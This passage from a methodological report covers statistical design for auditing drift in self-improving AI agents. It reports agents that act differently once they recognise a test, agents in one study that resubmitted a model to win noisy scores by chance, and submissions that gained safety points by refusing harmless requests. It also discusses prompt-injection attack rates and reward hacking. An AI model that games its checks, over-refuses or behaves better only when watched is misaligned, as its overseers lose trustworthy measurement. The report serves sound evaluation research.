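SkillOpt's skills told the agent to look through past transactions and related files before acting. This probably helped with the tasks, but it also exposed the agent to more planted text. No attack succeeded without exposure, so the attack success rate equals the exposure rate times the success rate among exposed cases. That is 0.820 × 0.605 for the unevolved agent and 0.943 × 0.562 with SkillOpt.

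Li and Zhu conclude from this that attack success rose because exposure increased, not because the agent became more compliant. The multiplication is correct, but the fall from 60.5% to 56.2% doesn't prove that the agent became more resistant. SkillOpt changed which cases were exposed, and attacks may rarely work on the 45 extra ones.

#### Counting episodes or lineages

SkillOpt turned 23 failures on harmless tasks into successes and 10 successes into failures. If all cases are independent, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.035 in its exact version and 0.024 in the simplest approximation, so the gain looks significant. Li and Zhu do not claim statistical significance, and the p-values were calculated for this report from their published figures.

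However, the cases came from only three lineages of 45 cases each, with net gains of 5, 7 and 1 cases. The average gain is 9.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9. A t-test on the three gains gives a p-value of 0.13 and a 95% interval from about −7 to +27 points. The data are therefore compatible with the process having no effect on average.

The choice of unit doesn't always change the conclusion. ReasoningBank had 25 gains and 9 losses, for a p-value of 0.009 with cases as the unit. Its three lineages agree more closely, and the p-value with lineages as the unit is about 0.03. Agreement in direction alone is weaker evidence. Li and Zhu note that several of SkillOpt's changes have the same sign in all three lineages, but if either sign were equally likely, all three would agree by chance a quarter of the time.

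Li and Zhu regard the 15 task families as the main experimental units, which is right for claims about other banking tasks. Judged by family, SkillOpt's result looks even weaker. In the 12 families whose checkers needed no repair, it gained only 2.8 points, or 3 cases out of 108. The other 10 of its 13 net gains came from the remaining three families.

The study also compared the unevolved agent's results on the same case between lineages. They differed in 10 of 135 comparisons, even at temperature 0. SkillOpt and the unevolved agent disagreed in 33 of 135 cases, so chance may account for a sizeable minority of those disagreements. Li and Zhu therefore don't attribute any individual loss to SkillOpt.

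#### Placebos that weren't neutral

Li and Zhu also tested a placebo for each method, giving the agent generic text in the same position as the learned material. The agent completed 76.3% of the harmless tasks with SkillOpt's placebo, so SkillOpt's gain falls from 9.6 points to 7.4 when measured against the placebo instead of against no added text. With ReasoningBank's placebo, the agent completed 69.6%, fewer than with no added text, so ReasoningBank's gain rises from 11.9 points to 16.3.

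ReasoningBank's attack success rate was 2.2 points below the unevolved agent's across all nine of the attackers' goals, but 2.2 points above it on the three goals where Li and Zhu tested placebos. On those three goals, it was also 5.9 points above its placebo's rate. A company deciding whether to install ReasoningBank needs the comparison with the unevolved agent on all nine goals. The placebo comparison is meant to test whether what the agent learned matters more than generic text in its place, but it can't do so cleanly because the lengths didn't match. SkillOpt's placebo was about twice as long as the real document, and ReasoningBank's was about a third shorter than the real memories. Li and Zhu therefore don't treat these contrasts as causal estimates.

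#### A broken agent that looked safe

Agent Workflow Memory seemed to make the agent much safer. Attack success fell from 49.6% to 19.5% and unauthorised changes from 58.3% to 21.7%. But the share of harmless tasks completed correctly also fell, from 74.1% to 31.9%.

The workflows contained formatting marks from a web-browsing system in which agents act by writing commands as text. The banking agent acts through function calls, so a command written as text does nothing. In 380 of 540 episodes, the agent imitated the format and never used a tool, so it could neither read planted instructions nor act on them. In episodes where planted instructions reached the agent, attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the unevolved agent.

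Li and Zhu removed the marks, left every other character of the workflows unchanged and ran the tests again. The agent then completed 75.6% of the harmless tasks, and attack success was 57.5%, higher than for the unevolved agent. They decided on this comparison after seeing the failure, but it isolates the cause well because only the marks differ. With this method's placebo, which was longer than the workflows, the agent still completed 70.4% of the tasks, so length can't explain the collapse.

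An audit that counts only bad actions can record a large safety gain when the agent has simply stopped acting. In the invented audit, an agent that stops reporting to users can't falsely tell them it has run a check, so its rate of false claims would fall to 0%. To catch such failures, a team can include harmless tasks at every checkpoint and record how often the agent uses a tool at all.

#### A control with no room to rise

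Li and Zhu also gave SkillOpt's documents to a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to see whether exposure would rise there too. The planted text reached that model in all 135 attacked cases without the documents and in 134 with them. Exposure could not have risen above the level without the documents, so the result doesn't show that the second model is immune to the effect.

Such a model would also be a bad control for difference-in-differences, because a control needs room to move in the direction the team is testing. Suppose a change in the simulated bank, unrelated to learning, raised exposure by 12 points wherever there was room. The Qwen agent would go from 82% to 94% and the DeepSeek agent would stay at 100%, so the team would wrongly attribute all 12 points to SkillOpt.

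### A baseline that could hardly fail

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants for safety failures caused by self-modification. It has 48 task sequences in a simulated workspace of emails, calendars, bills and health records. An agent first does ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, memory or tools after feedback. The researchers then switch off updating and give the agent five safety tests. One agent, for example, had written a tool that removes private details only on request instead of by default. The control is a paired agent that can't update itself.

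With three models, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and the paired control agents failed none. The self-modifying agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. The 44-point difference in failures does not measure how much self-modification raises the failure rate, because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept only starting tests that the control had passed, then revised them in search of versions that the self-modifying agent failed and the control passed, which largely explains why the controls had no failures.

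The paper also reports results for every version the search tried, including those it rejected. On these, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the controls failed 833 (24.3%). This gap of 7.9 points is much smaller, but it may still overstate the gap in ordinary use because the search was steering towards such gaps. The paper's very small p-values treat the attempts as independent, but the attempts came from only about 144 evolved agents, one for each sequence and model. Even if every attempt by a given agent had the same outcome, the gap would still be about two standard errors from zero. The difference on these tests is therefore probably real, but its size in everyday use is unknown.

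The search is useful for finding failures. It found concrete cases in which an agent with its self-made updates failed a test that its counterpart passed, though Das and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may not be representative. Rerunning both agents on the 720 chosen tests, with new random draws, would show how often each result repeats. To estimate how much self-modification raises the failure rate in general, a team would need tests chosen without looking at either agent's results.

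The paired agent also lacks every update, so the comparison attributes a failure to self-modification as a whole, not to any particular update. A language-model judge linked each failure to an earlier update, but that is an interpretation of the records. Das and colleagues explain that showing a particular tool or rule was responsible would require an agent that differs from the evolved one only in that item. In the invented audit, the team could delete one suspicious rule from the last checkpoint and run the same 100 scenarios again. They would not need a new lineage because the question concerns one saved agent.

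### When every arm improves itself

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) examines how a short statement of values affects an agent that keeps improving a program. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5, works through 15 sessions and starts each from the code it last saved. Four versions of its instructions contain different values. "Openness", for instance, favours bold changes, while "conservation" favours small, well-tested ones. One control tells the agent in a single sentence that it has no inherent values. A placebo matches the value statements in format and approximate word count but describes things like evening light and birdsong.

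Agents in every arm improve their code, so a difference between arms measures the effect of the statement rather than of self-improvement. Each arm has ten independent runs per task, and the run is the unit of analysis. A permutation test shuffles the runs' arm labels 10,000 times and counts how often the arm averages differ by at least as much as they did with the real labels.

On a programming-contest problem, the no-values agents scored 550,220 on average. Agents given the openness statement averaged 571,927 (p = 0.006), and those given the conservation statement averaged 511,544 (p = 0.005). Agents given the placebo statement averaged 549,616, and both effects were also significant against the placebo. On this task, the content of the statement affected the score, but adding a statement of that length had no noticeable effect by itself.

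The controls agreed less well when the agents wrote programs to play the game 2048. The placebo condition averaged 103,561 and the no-values condition averaged 126,177 (p = 0.037). The placebo's text about birdsong may have distracted the agent, or the difference may be chance, since at least one of six such comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time if the placebo did nothing. Either way, the choice of control affects the conclusion. The "Enhancement" condition, which stresses beating records, averaged 132,455. That is significantly better than the placebo (p = 0.014) but not significantly better than no values (p = 0.435). Before it sees the scores, a team should decide which comparison answers its question.

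In a follow-up on the contest problem, agents could also rewrite their own values. Here Liang and colleagues included a no-values arm with the same freedom, which makes a difference-in-differences calculation possible:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may rewrite them | Change | Change minus that of the no-values arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 | −16,840 |
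| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 | +23,152 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 | 0 |

Letting agents rewrite their values made little difference to those that started without any, so it doesn't change scores by itself. It lowered the scores of openness agents and raised those of conservation agents. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because these groups had the highest and lowest averages in the original experiment and new runs would tend to fall closer to the middle. The rewritten statements also grew to several times their original length and became more specific to the task, so the effects of content and length can't be separated. A placebo statement that grew at the same rate would help to separate them.

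## Changes in the auditor, the judge and the agent's recognition of tests

The comparisons so far assume that an audit measures the same thing at every checkpoint. But the score also depends on which model judges the transcripts, how hard the auditor pushes, and whether the agent believes the situation is real. If any of these changes during the series, the score can change even when the agent's disposition (how it would behave in ordinary work) stays the same. Such a change can also hide real drift in the agent's disposition.

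### Errors by the judge

A judge that records yes or no has a sensitivity, which is the share of misbehaving episodes that it flags, and a specificity, which is the share of innocent episodes that it clears. If p is the true rate of misbehaviour,

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge in the invented audit has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. At the first checkpoint, the agent misbehaves in 100 of 500 episodes. The judge flags 85 of these and 20 of the other 400, so the observed rate is 105/500, or 21%. If the true rate then rises to 25%, the observed rate is also 25%. The true rise of 5 points appears as a rise of 4 because the judge's errors multiply every change in the true rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.80 here.

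To detect a change of 4 points instead of 5, a team needs (5/4)², or about 1.6, times as many runs if the variance stays the same. But the variance grows a little because the judge's mistakes add noise to every episode. In the paired comparison of the first and last checkpoints, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.4 points and the power falls from 61% to 39%. The team would need about 1.8 times as many scenarios to bring the power back to 61%.

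Solving the formula for p gives a corrected rate of (observed rate − 0.05)/0.80. Dividing by 0.80 restores the 5-point rise on average, but it enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so the test gains no power.

Constant judge errors make a real change look smaller, but a new version of the judge can make an unchanged agent appear to change. If the specificity falls to 0.93, the judge wrongly flags 28 episodes instead of 20, and the unchanged agent appears to go from 21% to 22.6%. The team then has about an 11% chance of reporting a significant change, instead of 5%. With 500 scenarios the chance would be about 34%, because more data reduce the standard error but not the false rise of 1.6 points.

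A judge can also become less accurate without being updated, because the agent has changed. Suppose the rewritten instructions lead the agent to word its false reports more vaguely, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.70. If the true rate is 25%, the observed rate is then 21.25%, almost the same as its starting value.

### Keeping the judge constant

Even a team that fixes the judge's exact version can lose it, because providers withdraw old models. The team should therefore store every transcript in full, including tool results and any reasoning that the judge reads. After the last checkpoint, it can then rescore the whole series with one judge, in one batch, in random order and without checkpoint numbers or dates. If the provider changes the model partway through the batch, the random order spreads the effect about equally across checkpoints. Removing the numbers and dates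 prevents the judge from scoring a version as worse because it is later. In the invented audit, the team would also have to remove any line such as "version 7" from the agent's own instructions. Rescoring a lineage takes 5,500 calls to the judge but no new conversations.

If rescoring everything is too expensive, the team can use bridging, which means scoring a common set of transcripts with both the old judge and the new one and using the average difference to link the two parts of the series. If the judges disagree on 5% of transcripts, and the disagreements are independent, 500 transcripts give the estimated difference a standard error of √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point, which is too large to establish a shift of 1.6 points. Using all 5,500 transcripts would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points. The common set should include early and late checkpoints, because the shift depends on the true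 rate. The same loss of specificity adds 1.6 points at a true rate of 20% but only 1.0 at 50%.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so people also have to read a sample of episodes from each checkpoint without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs to include episodes the judge cleared as well as ones it flagged. In the example, reviewers who read all 105 flagged episodes would find the 20 false alarms but none of the 15 missed cases. Hand checks are also imprecise. With 200 innocent episodes, the estimated specificity has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so reviewers couldn't reliably tell 0.93 from 0.95. Anthropic spot-checked many scores by hand for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), but still warns that many of its criteria are subjective and that the judge's decisions add uncertainty.

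Rescoring repairs only faults that arise after the conversation has ended:

| What changed between checkpoints | Does rescoring repair it? | What the team can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's version, settings or rubric | Yes | |
| Judge's accuracy on the agent's new style | No | Check a sample from each checkpoint by hand |
| Auditor, or the simulated tools | No | Audit the saved checkpoints again under one set-up |
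| How often the agent recognises tests | No | Use more realistic scenarios, or suppress recognition inside the model |
| Agent selected or trained on the audit | No | Run sealed scenarios that nobody used for the selection |

### Changes in the auditor

Auditing tools change quickly. In January 2026, three months after Petri's release, Anthropic released version 2.0, which added 70 scenarios and revised the old ones. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0 changed the software's architecture in May. A team that always ran the latest version would have used three different audits in about seven months.

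A small difference in the auditor's persistence can change the measured rate of misbehavior as much as the drift the team is looking for. Suppose the invented agent has a 7.2% chance of giving way to any single approach, and the auditor tries three approaches per episode. Ignoring differences between scenarios, the agent misbehaves in 1 − 0.928³, or 20%, of episodes. If a new version of the auditor tries four approaches, the rate rises to 26%, although the agent is the same.

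Even an auditor that never changes will ask different questions at different checkpoints, because it reacts to the agent's replies. If the agent grows more guarded, the auditor may press harder and partly offset the change in the score. The score then measures how the agent behaves under this auditor's pressure. Scores are still comparable across checkpoints if the auditor's way of adapting stays fixed, but they don't measure how often the agent would fail a fixed set of questions. To measure that, a team can add scenarios that use the same scripted messages at every checkpoint. Recording the number of turns and rollbacks is also useful, but comparing only episodes of equal length is a mistake, because the agent's replies affect the length and the selected episodes may differ in kind between checkpoints.

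When a team has to replace the auditor, it is better off running the new version on both checkpoints it wants to compare. This takes 1,000 episodes and makes any shift in results between the auditors irrelevant. The team can instead estimate the shift by running the old and new versions on a copy of the first checkpoint. But the two auditors hold separate conversations, so with 500 episodes each the estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, far larger than in a comparison of judges on shared transcripts.

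### When the agent recognises the test

Some agents behave better when they notice that a situation is a test. This distorts a series of audits if recognition becomes more common over time. Suppose the invented agent never recognises the test at the first checkpoint and misbehaves in 20% of episodes. At the last checkpoint it recognises the test in a quarter of episodes, and it misbehaves in 5% of those and 25% of the rest. The score is still 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%, so it doesn't show that misbehaviour has risen by 5 points in the episodes the agent takes for real. Auditing a frozen copy of the first checkpoint again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge, auditor and scenarios haven't changed.

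Excluding every episode where the agent mentions a test would give the right answer in this example but not in general. Agents say they suspect a test mostly in contrived scenarios, which may also be the most tempting ones, and they can recognise a test without mentioning it.

#### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that recognition of tests grew during a single training process. The model refused or said it suspected a test in about 13% of the automated auditor's transcripts. Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features, patterns that people can often label. On tests of misconduct, several of the ten features that strengthened most were related to fake or fictional content.

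The researchers then suppressed such patterns. They chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity. Ten were features, and four were derived from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. While the model worked through a test, they pushed its activity against one direction at every token. On 100 prompts that offered a chance to misbehave, more than 80% of the unmodified model's responses expressed suspicion of a test, and none contained misbehaviour. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less frequent. Suppressing some of them also produced misbehaviour, usually in 1% to 5% of cases and at most in 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features with equal force produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any interference.

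The early snapshot recognised tests less often, misbehaved slightly even without suppression, and reacted more strongly to suppression. Anthropic concludes that recognition probably accounts for some of the improvement during training and that the model also improved in ways unrelated to it. An audit of drift needs to separate these two causes, but these experiments can't measure how much each contributed. The researchers tuned the strength of suppression to bring out large effects, and the 8% or 9% is the highest of 14 results. Anthropic acknowledges that suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The effect also depended on the test, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research but staying at zero on a test about financial crime.

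#### Newer models

Later system cards report more recognition of tests and mostly small effects on behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this recognition modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects on other tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model states such recognition significantly more often than earlier models did, with modest effects on behaviour so far. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, adds that recognition is not always stated.

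The most recent figures come from looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. For each audit transcript, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the findings link recognition to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because a choice shaped by recognition might be harmless, such as remarking that a message looks staged. Treating the figures as a rise also requires assuming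 that the investigator and the judge stayed the same across the four models.

Counting an agent's remarks about tests is also an unreliable way to track whether it recognizes them. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in how the refusals were phrased. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's internal results showed more stated recognition in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while Petri showed the opposite. When two audits of one model disagree like this, a team shouldn't read much into a small trend from either.

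A team with access to the weights can run the suppression experiment on its first and last checkpoints, with random features as a control, and see whether the change in misbehaviour between them grows. Without that access, it can only make the tests harder to recognise.

#### More realistic tests

Petri 2.0 introduced two measures to make tests harder for the agent to recognize. A classifier checks each message from the auditor before the agent sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later and less obvious point.

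Anthropic tested these changes on ten target models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript. Using several auditors and judges makes the results depend less on the quirks of any one model, and if a provider withdraws one judge, researchers can still compare old and new scores from the other two. In Claude models, stated recognition of tests fell by a median of 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both.

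For most targets, misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, especially with both measures in place. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity because it was now buried in ordinary material, so the lower score didn't mean that they would have resisted it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a similar filter reduced recognition by about 25% but increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. More realism can therefore raise or lower a score, so revised scenarios, like new ones, need their own baseline from the first checkpoint.

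Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. They tested for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell audits from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This gives some reason to trust hacking scores from less realistic audits, though at a win rate of 32.8% models could still recognise many audits as tests.

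### Selecting or training on the audit

Anthropic suspects that test recognition increased in Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because the company had extended its safety training to behaviour resembling what the tests cover. More generally, once a team trains an agent on audit material or uses audit scores to choose between checkpoints, the audit scores are no longer an independent measurement.

Releasing the checkpoint with the lowest score biases that score downward, even if nobody trains on the audit. Suppose all eleven checkpoints of the invented agent have a true rate of 20% on the 100 scenarios, and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. The lowest of the eleven scores will average 17.8%, and the lowest of 150 would average about 16.3%. New episodes of the chosen checkpoint would average 20%. As with a lineage picked by its score, the team also needs scenarios that played no part in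 the choice.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports such selection on a large scale. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train small open models out of ten failings, such as deception or obeying instructions planted in data. Five agents worked on each failing in parallel for up to 48 hours. After each attempt, the agents saw the trained model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions, and tried to improve those scores. The winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this biases its score upwards.

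Some agents exploited noise in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard before the researchers excluded it.

Fitting to a single test was a bigger problem than luck. When the agents worked on planted instructions with only one benchmark as their target, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failing and made the score on a third 11.9% worse. With several varied benchmarks, the gains carried over, and the leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failings. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and saved Petri, which had played no part in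 any choice, for the final test.

For two failings they ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 audits each. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Model | Deception | Planted instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
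| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle, with little or none between the middle and the top. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that four methods per failing are too few to show that the benefit levels off. Still, a team that chooses among good checkpoints based on a few points of audit score may gain nothing.

In other runs, Petri supplied the score that the agents tried to improve. The researchers expected models to gain safety points by refusing more, so they rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. They also rejected submissions that showed more signs of recognising the test, though this check covered only signs visible in the conversation. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 on the search's scale but was rejected because it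 refused too much. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent had used Petri to guide its search, so only a test not used in the search could show how much of the 65% would hold outside Petri.

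## How many lineages, scenarios and episodes a small shift requires

After choosing its controls and fixing its judge, a team must decide how many lineages, scenarios and episodes to run. The calculation is simplest when the team compares lineages that received the intervention with control lineages from the same starting state, all audited at one late checkpoint.

### Lineages per arm

Suppose every lineage in both arms faces the same S scenarios, R times each. A lineage's score differs from the average for its arm because lineages end in different places and because episodes are random. Its variance is therefore the lineage variance plus the episode variance divided by S × R. Averaging n lineages divides this by n, and subtracting one arm's average from the other's doubles it. For 80% power at the 5% level, the shift has to be at least 2.8 standard errors of that difference. Squaring both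 sides and solving for n gives

lineages per arm = 15.7 × (lineage variance + episode variance/(S × R)) / shift²

where 15.7 is 2 × 2.8². For 90% power the multiplier is 21, and for 80% power at the 1% level it is 23.4.

In the invented audit, with 100 scenarios run five times each, the sum in brackets is 0.0016 + 0.0002 = 0.0018. A 5-point shift then requires 15.7 × 0.0018/0.0025 = 11.3 lineages, so 12 per arm. The other entries follow in the same way:

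| Shift to detect | 1 episode per scenario | 5 episodes per scenario | Unlimited episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 103 lineages per arm | 71 | 63 |
| 5 points | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 points | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For the 5-point shift, going from one episode per scenario to five saves five lineages per arm, and no further number of episodes saves more than one. A 2-point shift is out of reach for most teams. With five episodes per scenario it takes 142 lineages in all. The 71 that rewrite their instructions make 710 rewrites between them, and the two arms together need 71,000 episodes at the last checkpoint alone. (The run counts that Bjarnason and colleagues give for coding agents come from the same formula without the lineage variance, so they apply only to a comparison of two fixed agents.)

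#### Three lineages per arm

Many teams will start from the number of lineages they can run and work out how small a shift they could detect. With three lineages per arm and five episodes per scenario, the standard error is 3.5 points, as calculated earlier, and the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 times that, or 9.7 points.

Even this is optimistic, because the 2.8 assumes that the team knows the variance. If the team has to estimate the variance from the same six lineages, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors and the allowance for power from 0.84 to 0.94. The minimum detectable change is then 3.72 × 3.46, or about 13 points. *Reconciling research and implementation in micro health insurance experiments in India*, a trial protocol, uses t values of this kind in its planning formula from the start. In the table above, the same correction adds about one lineage to nearly every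 entry, but it raises the entry for a 10-point shift with five episodes from 3 to 5.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) shows that three runs are often too few to rank two coding agents correctly. It compares six pairings of a coding agent with a language model by AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. If three runs are drawn for each of two pairings that share a model, the weaker pairing has the higher average AUC in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the largest gap between any two pairings, 0.0095, would take about 20 runs of each, and detecting the largest gap between two that share a model, 0.0053, would take about 66.

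#### A limit that more episodes can't remove

Designers of medical trials face this problem when they can enlarge each clinic's sample but can't recruit more clinics. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) give a quick check of whether a trial has enough clusters, such as clinics. The number of clusters per arm must exceed the number of people each arm would need if everyone were independent, multiplied by the intraclass correlation. In the invented audit, each arm would need 638 independent episodes to detect a 5-point shift, and 638 × 0.0157 is just over 10. So 10 lineages per arm can't reach 80% power with any number of episodes, but 11 can. With three lineages per arm, unlimited episodes would lower the minimum detectable change only from 13 points to 12.

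One example is a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, with 20 midwifery teams per arm and a target rise from 40% to 50%. If women were randomised independently, the trial would need 385 per arm. Because whole teams are randomised, the number of teams per arm must exceed 385 times the intraclass correlation, which similar trials had put between 0.005 and 0.07. At the low end that product is about 2, and 22 women per team are enough. At the high end it is 27, so with 20 teams the trial can't detect a 10-point rise however many women each team recruits. The smallest rise it could detect is about 12 points, with 189 women per team. An audit team that doesn't know its lineage variance has the same problem, because the sample it needs may be easy or impossible to collect depending on which plausible value is correct.

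### Scenarios

The formula treats scenarios and repeats as interchangeable, so 500 scenarios run once count the same as 100 run five times. That is true only if two interactions are negligible, and both shrink with more scenarios but not with more repeats.

The lineage-by-scenario interaction arises when lineages differ in where they misbehave, as when one gets worse with invoices and another with calendars. It adds its variance, divided by the number of scenarios S, to the variance of each lineage's score. For the memoryless network in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, the interaction variance was almost six times the seed variance. Averaged over 64 maps, it came to less than a tenth of the seed variance, but with ten maps it would have been more than half. If a team estimates lineage variance from the spread of lineage scores on the same scenarios, the estimate already includes this term, and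 adding it again would count it twice.

The intervention-by-scenario interaction arises when the intervention's average effect differs between scenarios. If the 100 scenarios are the whole target, the team can ignore the interaction. If they are a sample, the interaction adds its variance divided by the number of scenarios to the variance of the difference between arms, and more lineages don't reduce this term. Suppose the effect has a variance of 0.01 across scenarios, which adds 0.0001. To detect a 5-point shift, the difference can have a variance of at most (0.05/2.8)², or 0.00032. That leaves 0.00022 for everything else, so the requirement rises from 12 lineages per arm to 17. For a 2-point shift the limit is 0.00005, half of what the scenarios alone contribute, so no number of lineages is enough unless the team uses more than about 200 scenarios.

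#### Comparing two checkpoints of one lineage

When the question is only whether a particular last checkpoint is worse than the first, the lineage variance drops out and scenarios become the sample. Miller derives the number required for a paired comparison. With R episodes per scenario at each checkpoint and equal episode variances, it is

scenarios = 7.85 × (variance of the true changes + 2 × episode variance/R) / shift²

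In the invented audit, with a variance of 0.01 for the true changes, the team needs 157 scenarios with five episodes each to detect a 5-point rise. The planned 100 scenarios gave a power of 61%. The team would need 660 scenarios with one episode each, 63 with 20 episodes each, and 32 even with unlimited episodes.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example uses the variance of 1/9 that came from the error in his paired calculation. With the correct variance of 1/12, the number falls to 727. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) applies his formula to games, with opponents in place of questions and random seeds in place of repeats. It calculates what fraction of the gaps between models would be detectable with a given number of seeds. An audit team could list the shifts that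 would change its decision and do the same calculation for them.

#### Agents that test their own edits

Agents that test their own edits before keeping them also need large samples. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. In an experiment with data-science coding problems, they generated 288 modifications and checked each on 48 validation tasks. In a separate evaluation with fresh runs, about a third had estimates that met the target for improvement without too much change elsewhere, but only two passed validation. For one rejected modification, the fresh runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the evaluation tasks, but the 48 validation tasks had been too few to establish the required improvement.

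They also prove that the number of runs needed grows as an agent approaches a perfect score. If u is the remaining gap, on the order of 1/u² runs are enough to validate a further gain in the cases they construct. In the worst case, any procedure with a low rate of wrong approvals and a reasonable chance of approving a real gain needs at least Z/(10u) runs on average, where Z is the current failure rate. This lower bound describes how the requirement grows but is too loose for planning, since a failure rate of 20% and a remaining gap of 0.1 percentage points give a minimum of only 20 runs.

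The same arithmetic applies to harmful edits. If each of the ten rewrites in the invented audit raises misbehaviour by half a point, detecting the effect of one rewrite would take more than 12,000 scenarios at five episodes each, even if the rewrite affected every scenario equally. Detecting the total rise of 5 points would take 157 scenarios. Checking each edit separately can therefore miss a change that a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would find.

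### Dividing a budget between lineages and episodes

Lineages and episodes rarely cost the same. Suppose a lineage costs as much to produce as C episodes cost to run and score. The team wants the lowest total cost for a given standard error, which it gets with

episodes per lineage = √(C × episode variance / lineage variance)

If a lineage in the invented audit costs as much as 1,000 episodes, this is √(1,000 × 0.10/0.0016), or 250. The next table gives the cost of each arm, in units of one episode, for detecting a 5-point shift:

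| Episodes per lineage | Lineages per arm | Cost per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17 | 18,700 |
| 250 | 13 | 16,250 |
| 500 | 12 | 18,000 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 66,000 |

The number of episodes per lineage doesn't have to be exact, because using half or double the ideal number raises the cost by only 8%, before rounding to whole lineages. Running thousands of episodes on each lineage because episodes are easy to add is a costly mistake. Because of the interactions described above, the 250 episodes should cover as many of the team's scenarios as possible, for example 250 scenarios once each.

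The rule doesn't depend on the size of the shift, so a team looking for a smaller shift should make more lineages and audit each one as before. The best number of episodes does depend heavily on the cost ratio. If a lineage costs only as much as ten episodes, as it might when an agent just edits a short note, the best number is 25. If the team audits all eleven checkpoints equally, each episode at the last checkpoint requires ten more at the earlier ones. The ratio then falls from 1,000 to about 91, and the best number falls to 75 episodes per checkpoint.

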